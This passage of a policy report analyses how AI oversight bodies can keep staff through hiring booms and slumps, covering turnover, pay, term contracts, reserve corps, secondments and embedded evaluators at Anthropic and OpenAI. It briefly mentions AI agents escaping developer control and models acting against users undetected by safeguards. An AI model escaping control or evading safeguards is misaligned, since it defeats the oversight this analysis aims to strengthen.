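
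AISI's budget looks fairly safe from a short slump. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, from Hürriyet Daily News, reports an extra £120 million. This would raise AISI's average budget from £60 million to £90 million a year if the government spread it over the same four years, but the period is not clear. However, no law specifically protects AISI, and its money comes from a departmental budget. By September 2026, its minister worked across the Cabinet Office and a merged business and science department. A future minister with less interest in AI could give the institute other work or a smaller share of the budget.

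The case for AISI's hiring exemptions rested partly on an urgent government goal, so it would be harder to make if ministers stopped treating AI risk as urgent. People hired under an exemption have fixed-term jobs. If interest faded, AISI could lose many of them when their terms ended, even in a slump when few companies were trying to hire them. The weaker team might then get less access to models, and that access is one of the reasons specialists join.

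CAISI has the least protection. Congress sets its budget every year, and by July 2026 the bill to write it into law had only passed committee. A slump would be its best chance to hire experienced engineers, but with $10 million it could not hire many. A loss of political interest would hurt it even in a boom, because its tours of duty would end on schedule and the people finishing them could easily find better-paid work.

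The AI Office would keep its legal duties in a slump unless the law changed, but its staff would be less secure. The Commission's call for 2027 recruits makes the jobs subject to that year's budget and to the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or stop hiring. Someone who starts a one-year contract in June 2027 would need an extension in June 2028, a few months into the new long-term budget. A slump might bring European specialists home from California and ease the shortage of eligible candidates, but if EU governments wanted savings in 2028, the Commission could shrink the enforcement team by letting contracts end.

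## Recruitment plans, pay rules and contracts that hold through the cycle

An oversight body can prepare for a boom by hiring more people than it needs during the preceding slump. In the calculation below, a body of 100 that enters a boom with 20 extra staff and then hires nobody does about as much work two years later as one that has replaced everyone who left. Special pay and faster hiring can also help, but the US government has cut bonuses while skilled staff were still in demand, and has taken months to bring in people it had already selected. A body that relies on fixed-term contracts can lose most of its staff in a slump without dismissing anyone.

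### How turnover reduces the work a body can do

A body's size next year depends on three numbers:

staff next year = staff this year × (1 − turnover rate) + new hires

If the body replaces everyone who leaves, its size stays the same, but higher turnover makes its staff less experienced. At an annual turnover rate of *t*, each person has a (1 − *t*)² chance of staying two years, so the share of staff in their first two years is 1 − (1 − *t*)². At 15% turnover, the rate among the SEC's attorneys, accountants and examiners in 2000, a body of 100 has 28 people in their first two years. At 6%, the SEC's rate in 2002, it has 12.

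Suppose newcomers do half the work of their experienced colleagues during those two years, roughly the time SEC recruits needed to become fully productive. A body of 100 people then does the work of 86 experienced people if 28 are newcomers, and of 94 if 12 are. A boom would therefore reduce the body's output by the work of about eight experienced people without changing its headcount.

These figures are optimistic because they leave out the time colleagues spend training new staff and any gap before the body fills a post. If posts stay empty for six months, a body with 100 posts and 15% turnover has only about 93 people at any time, who do the work of about 80.

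### Three plans for a two-year boom

Suppose turnover is 6% in a slump and 15% in the two-year boom that follows. The body can replace its leavers, freeze hiring, or hire 20 extra people in the last year of the slump and then freeze hiring. Working capacity in the table is the number of experienced people who would do the same amount of work as the body's actual staff.

| Plan | Staff at start of boom | Staff after two years | Capacity at start | Capacity after one year | Capacity after two years |
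|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace leavers | 100 | 100 | 94 | 90 | 86 |
| Freeze hiring | 100 | 72 | 94 | 82 | 72 |
| Hire 20 extra in the slump, then freeze | 120 | 87 | 104 | 91 | 87 |

The body that hired early ends up with 13 fewer people than the one that replaced its leavers, but does slightly more work because everyone has been there for at least two years. It also doesn't need to find 30 recruits when AI companies are hiring hardest. However, it has nobody in training. A third year of the freeze would leave it with 74 people, while the body that replaced its leavers would still do the work of 86.

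Hiring some extra staff before the boom and some during it works better. If the body enters the boom with 120 people and then hires eight a year, it has just over 100 staff after two years and does the work of 94, as much as an ordinary body did in the slump. It needs 16 recruits during the boom instead of 30.

At IFP's estimate of about $350,000 a year per person, 20 extra people cost $7 million for each year they work in the slump. During the boom, building up early and then freezing hiring takes about 205 person-years of staff time, compared with 200 for replacing leavers. The plan's extra cost therefore depends mainly on how long the slump lasts. For a team of 28, roughly what CAISI's appropriation would support, a build-up of a fifth would cost about $2 million a year.

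The plan is less attractive if people hired in a slump leave quickly when better jobs appear, as some of Florida's police recruits did. If the extra 20 left at 30% a year and everyone else at 15%, the body would have 82 people after two years instead of 87.

Turnover can also be much higher than 15%. In 2025, US agencies that oversee science lost between 7% and 30% of their staff, while recruits made up no more than 2% of the workforce, according to Zhang (2026), a science policy reporter at the American Institute of Physics. An agency at the top of both ranges would shrink from 100 people to 72 in one year, whereas the frozen body in the table takes two years to fall that far.

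### Pay scales and bonuses

US agencies can pay scarce staff more in several ways. GAO's *Federal Pay* (2017) counted how many people received each kind of payment at the 26 large agencies it surveyed.

| Payment | Main limit | Recipients in fiscal 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Special rates for an occupation | $161,900 a year (2017) | 77,696 |
| Retention incentive | 25% of pay for one person or 10% for a group, and up to 50% with central approval | 13,598 |
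| Student loan repayment | $10,000 a year and $60,000 in total, for at least three years' service | 7,860 |
| Recruitment incentive | 25% of pay for each year of agreed service, up to a full year's pay | 7,243 |
| Critical position pay | $207,800 a year (2017), for at most 800 posts across the government | 34 |

Fewer than 6% of these agencies' staff received any special payment. Limits on top salaries also make the payments least useful for senior researchers. Even a 50% retention incentive on the ordinary federal maximum of $195,200 would bring pay to about $293,000, less than a third of a $1 million company package. Other limits on total pay could reduce that amount.

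A special pay scale raises salaries for everyone in an occupation. In a boom, it helps a body make better offers and gives existing staff less reason to look elsewhere, although any effect of the SEC's new scale on resignations was too small to detect. In a slump, the body keeps paying higher salaries to people who have few other offers. A special scale also needs regular updating. More than 139,000 federal employees received special rates between 2001 and 2005, but the number then fell by almost half, partly because ordinary local pay adjustments had caught up.

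Retention bonuses look better suited to the cycle, because a government body can start them in a boom and stop them in a slump. But their timing has often depended on budgets. From June 2011 to November 2016, through years of economic recovery, the White House budget office and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) capped spending on recruitment, relocation and retention incentives at its 2010 level.

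The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, paid over $138 million in cyber incentives from 2020 to 2024. Its personnel office kept no records of who had received what, according to The Record's *DHS inspector general*. FEDmanager's *Money Meant to Retain Top Cyber Talent Was Misused by CISA* reports that at least 240 ineligible people in one support office got $21,000 to $25,000 a year. Some staff thought the inspector general's audit lacked context and feared it would give the administration an excuse to end a programme they considered vital, according to Geller's *CISA audit sparks debate about cybersecurity pay incentives*. The administration did decide to end the programme, which by then covered nearly half of the agency's employees, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Slashes Pay Incentives at Already Weakened Cyber Agency*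 (2025).

Bonuses for everyone are usually poor value, because most of the money goes to people who would have stayed anyway. Suppose a body with 100 staff and an average salary of $150,000 pays everyone a 10% bonus, which costs $1.5 million a year. If turnover falls from 15% to 12%, the body keeps three more people at $500,000 each. Replacing an experienced person costs about one year of lost work, or $350,000, if the replacement works at half capacity for two years. The bonus would therefore have to prevent at least five departures a year to break even. A 25% bonus for the 15 people who would be hardest to replace would cost about $560,000 and pay for itself if it kept two of them.

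Few agencies know whether their bonuses work. Ten told GAO they had documented assessments of their special payments, but only three had any information about results. OPM's *Assessing the Effectiveness of Compensation Flexibilities* now tells agencies to set measurable targets, such as a lower vacancy rate. An AI body would best judge a bonus by comparing the resignation rate of recipients with that of similar specialists who did not receive it, because resignations fall in a slump whatever the body pays.

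Recruitment incentives could be more useful in a slump than in a boom. Someone hired on $150,000 who agrees to stay four years could receive up to $150,000 extra, and the agreement would still be in force when companies started hiring again. A company that wanted this person enough could offer to cover any repayment owed for leaving early, so the agreement would mostly retain people whose outside offers were only moderately better.

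Higher starting pay can also lead to a stalled career. In a discussion summarised in *Government AI Hire, Use, Buy (HUB) Roundtable Series* (Hague, Oxenstierna and Oschinski, 2025), some participants who work on government AI hiring said that agencies compete on pay by bringing in technical staff at the top three grades of the ordinary scale, which leaves those staff little room for promotion. The SEC's attorneys complained of the same problem in 2001. A separate senior grade for specialists who do not manage anyone would give technical staff a further promotion to work towards.

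### Direct hiring, candidate lists and trainees

Direct-hire authority lets a US agency appoint a qualified person without rating and ranking all the applicants. OPM granted it for several kinds of AI job after October 2023, and agencies then used it in about 30% of their AI job notices, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024). The authority helps most in a boom, when good candidates quickly take other jobs. In a slump more people apply, so an agency that skips the comparison is more likely to miss a better candidate. It may also find the authority harder to justify once skills are no longer scarce.

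Faster selection helps little if later steps are slow. OPM launched the Tech Force in December 2025 to bring early-career technologists into government for two years, with a goal of 1,000 people in the first group. It assesses applicants centrally and uses a streamlined hiring authority, but in May 2026 only 10 of the roughly 200 people agencies had hired had started work, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). The Energy Department's chief information officer blamed lengthy onboarding. By mid-November, about 500 were at work.

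Security clearances typically take two to six months, and sometimes longer, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*. LawAI recommends interim clearances, which let people start before the final decision. While recruits wait, an AI body could also give them unclassified work, such as testing open-weight models.

Several agencies can hire from each of the Tech Force's shared lists of candidates who have already passed an assessment, according to Federal News Network's *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates* (2026). This saves each agency from running its own competition, but doesn't guarantee candidates a job. In the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which used a similar system until 2025, an average of half the finalists over ten years never obtained a federal post. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, which LawAI thinks deterred some of them. Tech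 Force agencies also have to pay the salaries from their own budgets.

Candidate lists go out of date much faster in a boom, so they are most useful in a slump, particularly when a hiring freeze is about to end. OPM guidance quoted by FEDweek allows agencies to keep advertising, assessing and interviewing during a freeze, as long as they make no offers for frozen posts. An AI body could prepare a list during the freeze and make offers the week it ends, but should tell candidates plainly that there may be no job.

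A participant in a discussion summarised by Hague and colleagues said that agencies should be ready to act when technology companies lay off many staff or in any future "AI winters". A federal job fair in autumn 2023, after a wave of layoffs, suggests that agencies can recruit at such times if they have vacancies. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force reports that 32 agencies advertised about 100 jobs to 4,500 people and made more than 100 hires. The online fair of 2002 filled fewer than half of its jobs. The task force does not report how many of the 2023 recruits came from companies that were cutting staff.

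Many people also want to train. In July 2026 the Pentagon closed applications for its cyber apprenticeships early, after receiving more than 15,000 (Graham 2026, *Pentagon closes cyber apprenticeship applications early after receiving over 15,000*). In August OPM set a goal that at least 33% of the government's external recruits should be early in their careers (Newhouse 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*).

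Hiring trainees works throughout the cycle, since beginners are easier to hire than senior researchers in a boom and have few other options in a slump. But a training intake is easy to cut, because trainees produce little in their first year. For a body with 100 staff, eight trainees a year would match the boom hiring in the mixed plan above. If each took a fifth of a senior colleague's time for a year, training all eight would take the equivalent of 1.6 full-time senior staff.

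### Permanent jobs and fixed terms

Term appointments make hiring easier because an engineer who does not want a government career may agree to two years, and a finance ministry may approve a temporary post when it would refuse a permanent one. The 2023 hiring drive let US agencies appoint temporary AI staff for up to four years and adjust the usual qualifications.

The danger comes when a government stops renewing terms. Suppose a body has spread the start dates of its 100 staff evenly. A slump begins, 6% of staff resign each year, and a freeze blocks both new hires and renewals.

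| Contract | Staff after one year | Staff after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 94 | 88 |
| Five-year terms | 75 | 53 |
| Three-year terms | 63 | 29 |
| Two-year terms | 47 | 0 |

The shorter the contracts, the more staff the body loses in a slump, as it would in a boom, even though they would rather stay. The extra staff hired under the build-up plan would also be gone before the boom arrived.

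Something like this happened at two US health agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Both have special authority to hire scientists from outside the ordinary civil service for terms of up to five years. The agencies had routinely renewed these terms, but union representatives said that nobody whose term had expired since February 2025 could get a renewal (Rogin, 2025, *Skilled scientists at these government agencies are quietly being let go*). Just under 1,000 CDC scientists held such jobs. Some scientists at NIH got short extensions at the last minute, which made it hard to plan research. The Transmitter's *Acting NIH director extends appointments for senior neuroscientists on administrative leave* reports a similar reversal for three senior researchers.

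NIH's workforce fell from about 21,100 in fiscal 2024 to about 17,100, but the health department could still say that it was not pursuing mass dismissals of working scientists. KFF Health News found that roughly four in five of those who left had retired, resigned, transferred or reached the end of an appointment. Layoffs attract more attention and can be challenged, whereas a contract can expire without any notice for a court to block. Zhang reports that when three departments issued about 1,300 layoff notices during a government shutdown, a court temporarily blocked them and Congress then extended the block.

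The 2025 freeze applied to appointments of any length, according to OPM's *Hiring Freeze Extension FAQs*, so agencies could not get around it with new temporary posts.

Permanent jobs protect a body better in a slump, and their security probably attracts some applicants. They help less in a boom, because staff can still resign. A compromise is to give permanent jobs to a core of staff and fixed-term contracts to specialists whose skills may go out of date quickly. With 60 permanent staff and 40 on three-year terms, the body in the table would have 65 people after two years.

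Governments can also offer people on fixed terms a way to stay. The US Digital Corps, a fellowship for early-career technologists, was designed to end in a permanent federal job after two years. The Tech Force has no such guarantee. OPM's director has said he expects many fellows to move to private companies, although he also wants talent to remain in government for the long term. LawAI suggests letting fellows apply for permanent posts without competing against the public for up to three years after they complete the programme. A new House bill would give federal technology fellows a faster route to permanent jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*).

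These routes fail if a freeze also covers the permanent posts. For essential jobs, a government could make renewal automatic unless a named official refuses it in writing and gives a reason. A minister could still shrink the body, but the decision would be visible.

### Objections to building up staff in a slump

Extra staff could have too little to do. The US nuclear regulator, for example, hired for reactors that companies mostly did not build. An AI body can reduce this risk by basing extra hiring on how many staff it expects to lose, instead of on the industry's plans. With 15% annual turnover, it needs about 119 people at the start of a two-year boom to have 86 left at the end without hiring. For a three-year boom it would need 140, which would be hard to justify. In a slump, the extra staff could learn tests that only one colleague understands, repair old tests and examine open-weight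 models more thoroughly.

Their skills could also be out of date by the time the boom begins, which is a good reason not to give them routine office work while they wait. People who keep testing new models will keep learning, and should still be more useful than new recruits. A long slump with few new models would slow their learning, but it would slow everybody else's too.

Special pay can cause resentment, particularly when only one of two people doing similar work on the same team receives it. Managers may then extend it to people who do not qualify, which makes it expensive and easy to criticize. An AI body should therefore publish which skills earn special pay, review the list every year and keep records of each payment. Some resentment would remain, since a lawyer who is essential to an enforcement case may reasonably ask why only engineers qualify. If companies are also trying to hire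 that lawyer, the body should consider offering the lawyer special pay too.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody knows when a slump has started. By the time official figures confirm it, a government may already have frozen hiring. It would help if the finance ministry approved extra hiring in advance. It could allow the body to exceed its normal size by up to 20% when the body's recruitment figures pass an agreed level, and set aside the money during the boom. The ministry might still withdraw permission in a crisis, as it can with any budget.

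A false alarm would be fairly easy to reverse. If the body hired 20 extra people and the boom continued, it could stop replacing leavers and return to 100 staff in about 13 months at 15% turnover. In a real slump, with 6% turnover, the same reduction would take almost three years, so the body would tend to keep the extra people when it wanted them.

### Warning signs

Personnel records already contain most of the useful figures. The levels below are proposals based on the calculations above, and each body should adjust them to its own history.

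| Measure | How to calculate it | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Offer acceptance | Offers accepted as a share of offers made, for each type of job | Below two-thirds for two quarters |
| Hiring time | Median time from application to first day | More than three months |
| Newcomers | Share of staff in their first two years | Above 28% or below 5% |
| Sole experts | Essential tests or legal tasks that only one person can do | Any |
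| Expiring terms | Share of staff whose term ends within a year and who have no signed renewal | Above 10% |
| Experienced leavers | Resignations in a year as a share of staff with over two years' service | Above 15% |

A low share of newcomers can be misleading. In the body with the hiring freeze above, the share falls to zero after two years, so the average employee looks very experienced while the body shrinks. Managers should read this share together with total staff numbers and the number of expiring terms.

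The same measures can show when to expand. If candidates accept nearly every offer, experienced applicants become more common, and few staff resign, the labour market has probably weakened. Resignations alone are a poor guide in a small unit. A team of 36 with an underlying turnover rate of 15% would lose two people or fewer in about one year out of 13 by chance. Acceptance rates are also unreliable when a body makes only a few offers, so it should ask candidates who decline why they did so and where they went.

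Collecting these figures is easier than planning around them. GAO's *Information Technology* (2019) checked 24 federal agencies on eight IT workforce planning activities. At least 23 had done some work on three of them, including assessing gaps in skills and staffing, but most had done little or nothing on the other five. In 2024 comments that Stanford Law School reproduces, Stanford law professor Daniel Ho warned that the government's AI "talent surge" could become a "talent blip" without a forecast of staffing needs. An AI body should send its figures to the finance ministry and the legislature as well as its own managers, because managers usually cannot lift a hiring freeze or renew a term appointment that a minister has blocked.

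## Reserve staff, secondments and outside evaluators

An oversight body that can't hire enough permanent staff may be able to keep a list of reservists, borrow staff from companies and universities, or rely on independent evaluators. The best evidence that this can work comes from the FDIC, which increased the staff of one division ninefold after the 2008 financial crisis, mostly with temporary employees. AI bodies would find this harder because they have few former staff to call back, and an AI emergency could come during a boom, when employers are least willing to lend anyone. Outside evaluators add some capacity, but as of late 2026 the companies they assess still control much of what they can see and publish.

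### How the FDIC expanded after 2008

The FDIC had about 5,000 staff by 2008, down from a peak of 22,000 two decades earlier, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *You can bank on it*. In the mid-2000s, about 900 days passed without a bank failure. Nearly 500 banks failed between 2008 and 2013, more than 150 of them in 2010.

The FDIC division that closes failed banks and sells their assets grew from 227 people to more than 2,100 between 2008 and 2010. By 2011, 80% of its staff were on term appointments. The FDIC also hired nearly 500 term employees to examine banks. It opened offices in Chicago, Jacksonville and Irvine, near places where many banks were failing, and each office hired hundreds of people in six months. To hire quickly, the FDIC arranged with OPM to make more direct hires and to offer jobs to several applicants from one advertisement. For some posts, it asked applicants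 only for a résumé.

The FDIC brought back retired employees, and many of the division's recruits had worked as regulators or liquidators in earlier downturns. Because of cuts since the savings and loan crisis, the FDIC was short of staff, but thousands of people who knew the work were outside the agency. Someone who was 35 at the peak of that crisis was in their mid-fifties in 2009, still young enough to work. Closing a bank still meant valuing its loans, paying its depositors and finding a buyer, so they probably needed much less training than beginners.

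The Partnership does not report what happened to the term employees when their appointments ended. The FDIC later shrank, and its 2025 budget funded over 1,000 fewer staff than it had at the end of 2010. Term appointments probably let it shrink without mass layoffs. But it was short of examiners by 2023, so the surge had not given it a lasting reserve of supervisors. The article celebrates the official who ran the hiring, so it may give the surge too much credit for the recovery.

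The FDIC also needed a larger permanent staff. If 80% of about 2,100 people were on fixed terms, the other 420 or so were permanent, nearly twice as many people as the whole division had before the crisis.

An AI body could not easily copy this. The bank failures that created the FDIC's need for staff also put bankers out of work, but an AI emergency could happen when the industry is at its busiest. AI bodies also have few former employees to call on. An institute with 100 technical staff and 15% turnover loses only about 75 people in five years. If knowledge goes out of date at the slower of the two rates assumed earlier, someone who left the field five years ago would have kept 59% of what they knew, but at the faster rate they would have kept only 8%. Former evaluators who still work on AI would be much more useful, so a body should keep in touch with them and, where it can, keep their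 security clearances active.

### Two proposals for a reserve

In November 2025, O’Brien, Williams and colleagues proposed a National AI Reserve Corps for the United States in *Building AI Surge Capacity*. They work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Cambridge ERA and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). They are concerned about emergencies, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack or an AI agent escaping its developer's control, in which the government would need specialists within days or weeks. Even its faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months.

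The reserve would complete the slow steps in advance. A government office would recruit specialists from companies, universities, non-profits and government-funded research centres, and start their clearances at once. The highest clearances often take nearly a year or longer. A Top Secret clearance costs the government upwards of $5,000, so clearing 200 people would cost a little over $1 million. Only US citizens can get one, which excludes a large share of the AI specialists working in America.

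Members would keep their ordinary jobs, with job protection similar to that of military reservists, and train together perhaps twice a year. Former officials had warned O'Brien and colleagues that civilian reserves are especially prone to confusion over who is in charge. In an emergency, agencies would ask the office for people, and those it called up would serve as "special government employees", a legal status that allows up to 130 days of work a year under somewhat looser conflict-of-interest rules.

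Reservists could lose much of their income when called up, because the government might pay them ordinary civil service rates unless Congress allowed more. Someone with a $1 million annual pay package who served 130 days, about half a working year, would earn at most about $98,000 on the ordinary federal scale instead of $500,000. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want employers to make up as much of the difference as the law allows.

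The proposal for a reserve leaves open which part of government should run it. The Department of Homeland Security has the most relevant emergency experience, but several researchers at leading AI companies said they would be less likely to join a programme it sponsored. NIST already has CAISI, but CAISI has little money and a long list of tasks.

Mahmood (2026) proposes a "Tech Force Reserve" in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. The two plans use the same legal status for different purposes.

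| | National AI Reserve Corps | Tech Force Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Respond to AI emergencies | Bring private-sector technologists into government part-time, starting with a Pentagon pilot |
| When members work | When the office calls them up, plus training | Up to 130 days a year, not only in emergencies |
| Legal basis | Preferably a new law, though the executive branch could start it | Existing powers for a small pilot, with Congress authorising a larger one |
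| Money | Dedicated funding from Congress, with no amount given | $100 million for pay and clearances |

At the top ordinary salary, $100 million would pay for about 970 people to serve 130 days each, counting $5,000 per person for clearances but no other costs. That would be a large reserve, but Mahmood wants it mainly to help the Pentagon adopt AI. People who are good at installing AI systems may not know how to test them for dangerous abilities.

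Reserve members who work part-time regularly, rather than only in an emergency, stay familiar with the government's computers, rules and staff. An AI testing body could enrol evaluators under the emergency plan and have each run a real test for two or three weeks a year. It would learn who is good at the work and who turns up. It should also enrol more people than it needs. If half the members can come at short notice, it needs to enrol 80 to get about 40.

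Contracts may be quicker to arrange than a reserve. An agency can sign a standing agreement with several suppliers and order work from them as needed. Experts interviewed by O'Brien and colleagues said that the agreement takes several months or more to set up, and each order then takes from a few weeks to two months. An agency can also keep specialists on retainer and pay only for the hours they work. Either way, it has to sign the contract and clear the people before the emergency.

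### Staff on loan from companies and universities

In a secondment, an employer lends someone to the government for a fixed period. US agencies can already borrow people from universities, non-profits and government-funded research centres under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act and share the cost with the home institution. The act excludes for-profit companies, which employ many of the people an AI body would most like to borrow. The Pentagon has a separate exchange programme for company staff, and Mahmood wants to extend it to AI jobs across the government.

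Secondees from AI companies bring current knowledge but also divided loyalties. These companies pay staff partly in shares and options, so a secondee could lose money by reporting a serious flaw in their employer's model. Unlike a regulator who may hope to join a particular company later, a secondee already works for one. Secondees could also learn a competitor's secrets, or bring back details of the government's private tests that would help their company's next model pass.

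Governments can reduce these risks by requiring people to disclose their financial interests and sell shares, barring them from decisions about their employer, and using "ethical walls" to keep certain information from them. They can also grant waivers case by case. Few people would sell their shares for a few weeks of public service, so short secondments depend mostly on the other measures.

Strict rules would greatly limit the work a company secondee could do in AI testing. Someone on loan from OpenAI should not judge OpenAI's models, and Anthropic or Google might reasonably object to that person seeing theirs. The secondee could still build general testing tools, examine open-weight models from other developers and train junior staff. University researchers without company shares or consulting work could do much more, so they are often better secondees.

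In a boom, companies are reluctant to lend staff, and O'Brien and colleagues expect them to be even more reluctant in an emergency where they need the same people themselves. A company whose model caused the emergency might be keen to help, partly to limit damage to its reputation. Its engineers would know the model best but would also have the most serious conflict of interest. Companies also choose whom to lend, and may offer the people they can most easily spare.

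In a slump, a company with too little work may be glad to lend staff if the government pays their salaries. If it cuts jobs instead, it has nobody to lend, but the government can hire the people the company dismissed. They would no longer depend on the company for a salary, although they might still own its shares. A body that relies on borrowed staff therefore needs permission to turn a secondment into an ordinary appointment quickly. Otherwise a hiring freeze could stop it from keeping people it has cleared and trained.

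### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Governments could also leave more of the testing to independent organisations. The best known is METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that Beth Barnes founded after leaving OpenAI in 2022. It can pay much more than a government. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider interview, gives its top advertised salary as $503,000, more than two and a half times the ordinary federal maximum. METR still had only 35 staff, and Barnes said it was short of people rather than money.

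In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. The company began with a METR team in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. The six METR staff have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

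OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. The pilot appears much more restrictive than Altman's promise, as NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The table compares three of these arrangements, using terms from sources including Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

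| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, under Amodei's promise | Four months | Six weeks |
| Staff | Six | Six | People whom OpenAI has approved |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, including internal tools | An agreed scope covering training, tests and internal use | A handful of models and selected tests, with more only if OpenAI agrees |
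| Publication | METR publishes its results, but Anthropic can require some redactions | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI may ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |

METR also has a role at OpenAI, where it will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's promise. He also says Goodfire's work, which is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, looks a lot like contract work.

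Apollo cannot publish information from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo and Transluce may say publicly how such limits affected their conclusions. Apollo used this right in early December, when its head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits could leave Apollo unable to say whether the models can act against users, or whether safeguards would detect them doing so.

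AI companies have most of the power to end or narrow these arrangements. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce expire after a few weeks or months unless both sides agree to continue. Under the terms Transluce has described, it can take a dispute to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not to a court or regulator. Anthropic's promise has no end date, but Amodei called it unilateral. Before the October terms came out, Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it. He also quoted METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR can embarrass Anthropic by publishing a critical report or announcing that it has lost access, which is a real deterrent, but it lacks the protection of government bank supervisors, whom a bank cannot dismiss.

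Outside evaluators therefore replace only part of a public testing team. They may see more of a company's training process than AISI or CAISI does, but governments do not necessarily receive everything they find. Transluce's complete report will go to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, while everyone else will get a version that may be redacted. Outside evaluators also recruit from the same small pool as governments. The six METR employees at Anthropic are about 17% of METR's staff by the August count, so METR could not provide teams of that size to many companies without growing.

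### Whether outside evaluators could keep working through a slump

METR's income is fairly well protected from a fall in AI companies' revenue. METR has not accepted money from these companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. Its funders include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, individual donors and AISI. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the EU AI Office.

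But these sources could shrink together. Foundations and rich donors usually own shares, and a collapse in AI stocks would probably pull down much of the market. Governments might also cut their contributions to save money. METR also depends on AI companies for significant free use of their models. In one investigation of an OpenAI incident, it used about $400,000 in credits that OpenAI had donated, according to *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a hostile account of METR's work. A company short of cash could end such gifts or stop providing the staff and computers that embedded evaluators need.

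Foundation grants may fall more slowly than the market. If a foundation gives away a fixed share of its average wealth over the past three years, and its investments lose 30% and do not recover, its grants would be 10% below their original level in the first year, 20% below in the second and 30% below in the third. An evaluator funded this way would still have most of its money early in the slump, when laid-off specialists were easiest to hire. One that relied on company fees or venture capital would probably have to cut back sooner.

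Falling pay at AI companies would help outside evaluators recruit. Barnes says on the Effective Altruism Forum that METR has to compete directly with the companies for staff. But in a slump METR could have plenty of good applicants and too little money to hire them, the opposite of its position in August 2026. A government that had given up its own testers because METR could do the work would then be short of both its own testers and METR's.

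### Which tasks need permanent officials

Under US law, contractors can collect information and give advice, but only officials can exercise discretion on the government's behalf. Officials must also know enough to judge a contractor's work and come up with alternatives, or the contractor effectively makes the decision. O'Brien and colleagues think properly supervised outsiders could legally do most of the work in an AI emergency, such as finding out why a model went wrong and containing the damage.

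The same division makes sense for ordinary AI testing, in Britain and the EU as well as the United States.

| Work | Suitable for temporary or outside people | Work for permanent officials |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Building and running tests, including specialist ones | Choosing the questions, keeping the records and deciding how far to trust a result |
| Emergencies | Diagnosing the fault and suggesting how to contain it | Deciding what to do and whom to warn |
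| Enforcement | Technical advice and expert evidence | Demanding information, closing cases, ordering changes and imposing fines |
| Work inside companies | Examining training runs and internal monitoring | Setting minimum terms where the law allows, and following up findings |
| Reserves and contracts | Training exercises and help with technical interviews | Choosing people, checking conflicts of interest and supervising the work |

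Permanent officials need enough skill to notice when a company has supplied a convenient sample of data, or when a redaction has removed the evidence for a conclusion, even if outsiders are better at some tests. Ottenheimer says that METR spent its first two visits to OpenAI on 285 transcripts that the company had selected, and received the full set only on the third. An official with some experience of testing would know to ask how the company chose the 285.

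Supervising temporary staff also takes much of experienced staff's time. At one permanent official for every four temporary staff, roughly the FDIC division's ratio in 2011, a surge of 40 specialists would need ten officials, more than a third of the 28 people CAISI's appropriation could support. If CAISI lost its experienced staff in a boom or a hiring freeze, it could still call up 40 specialists, but few people would be left who could tell them what to test or check their findings.
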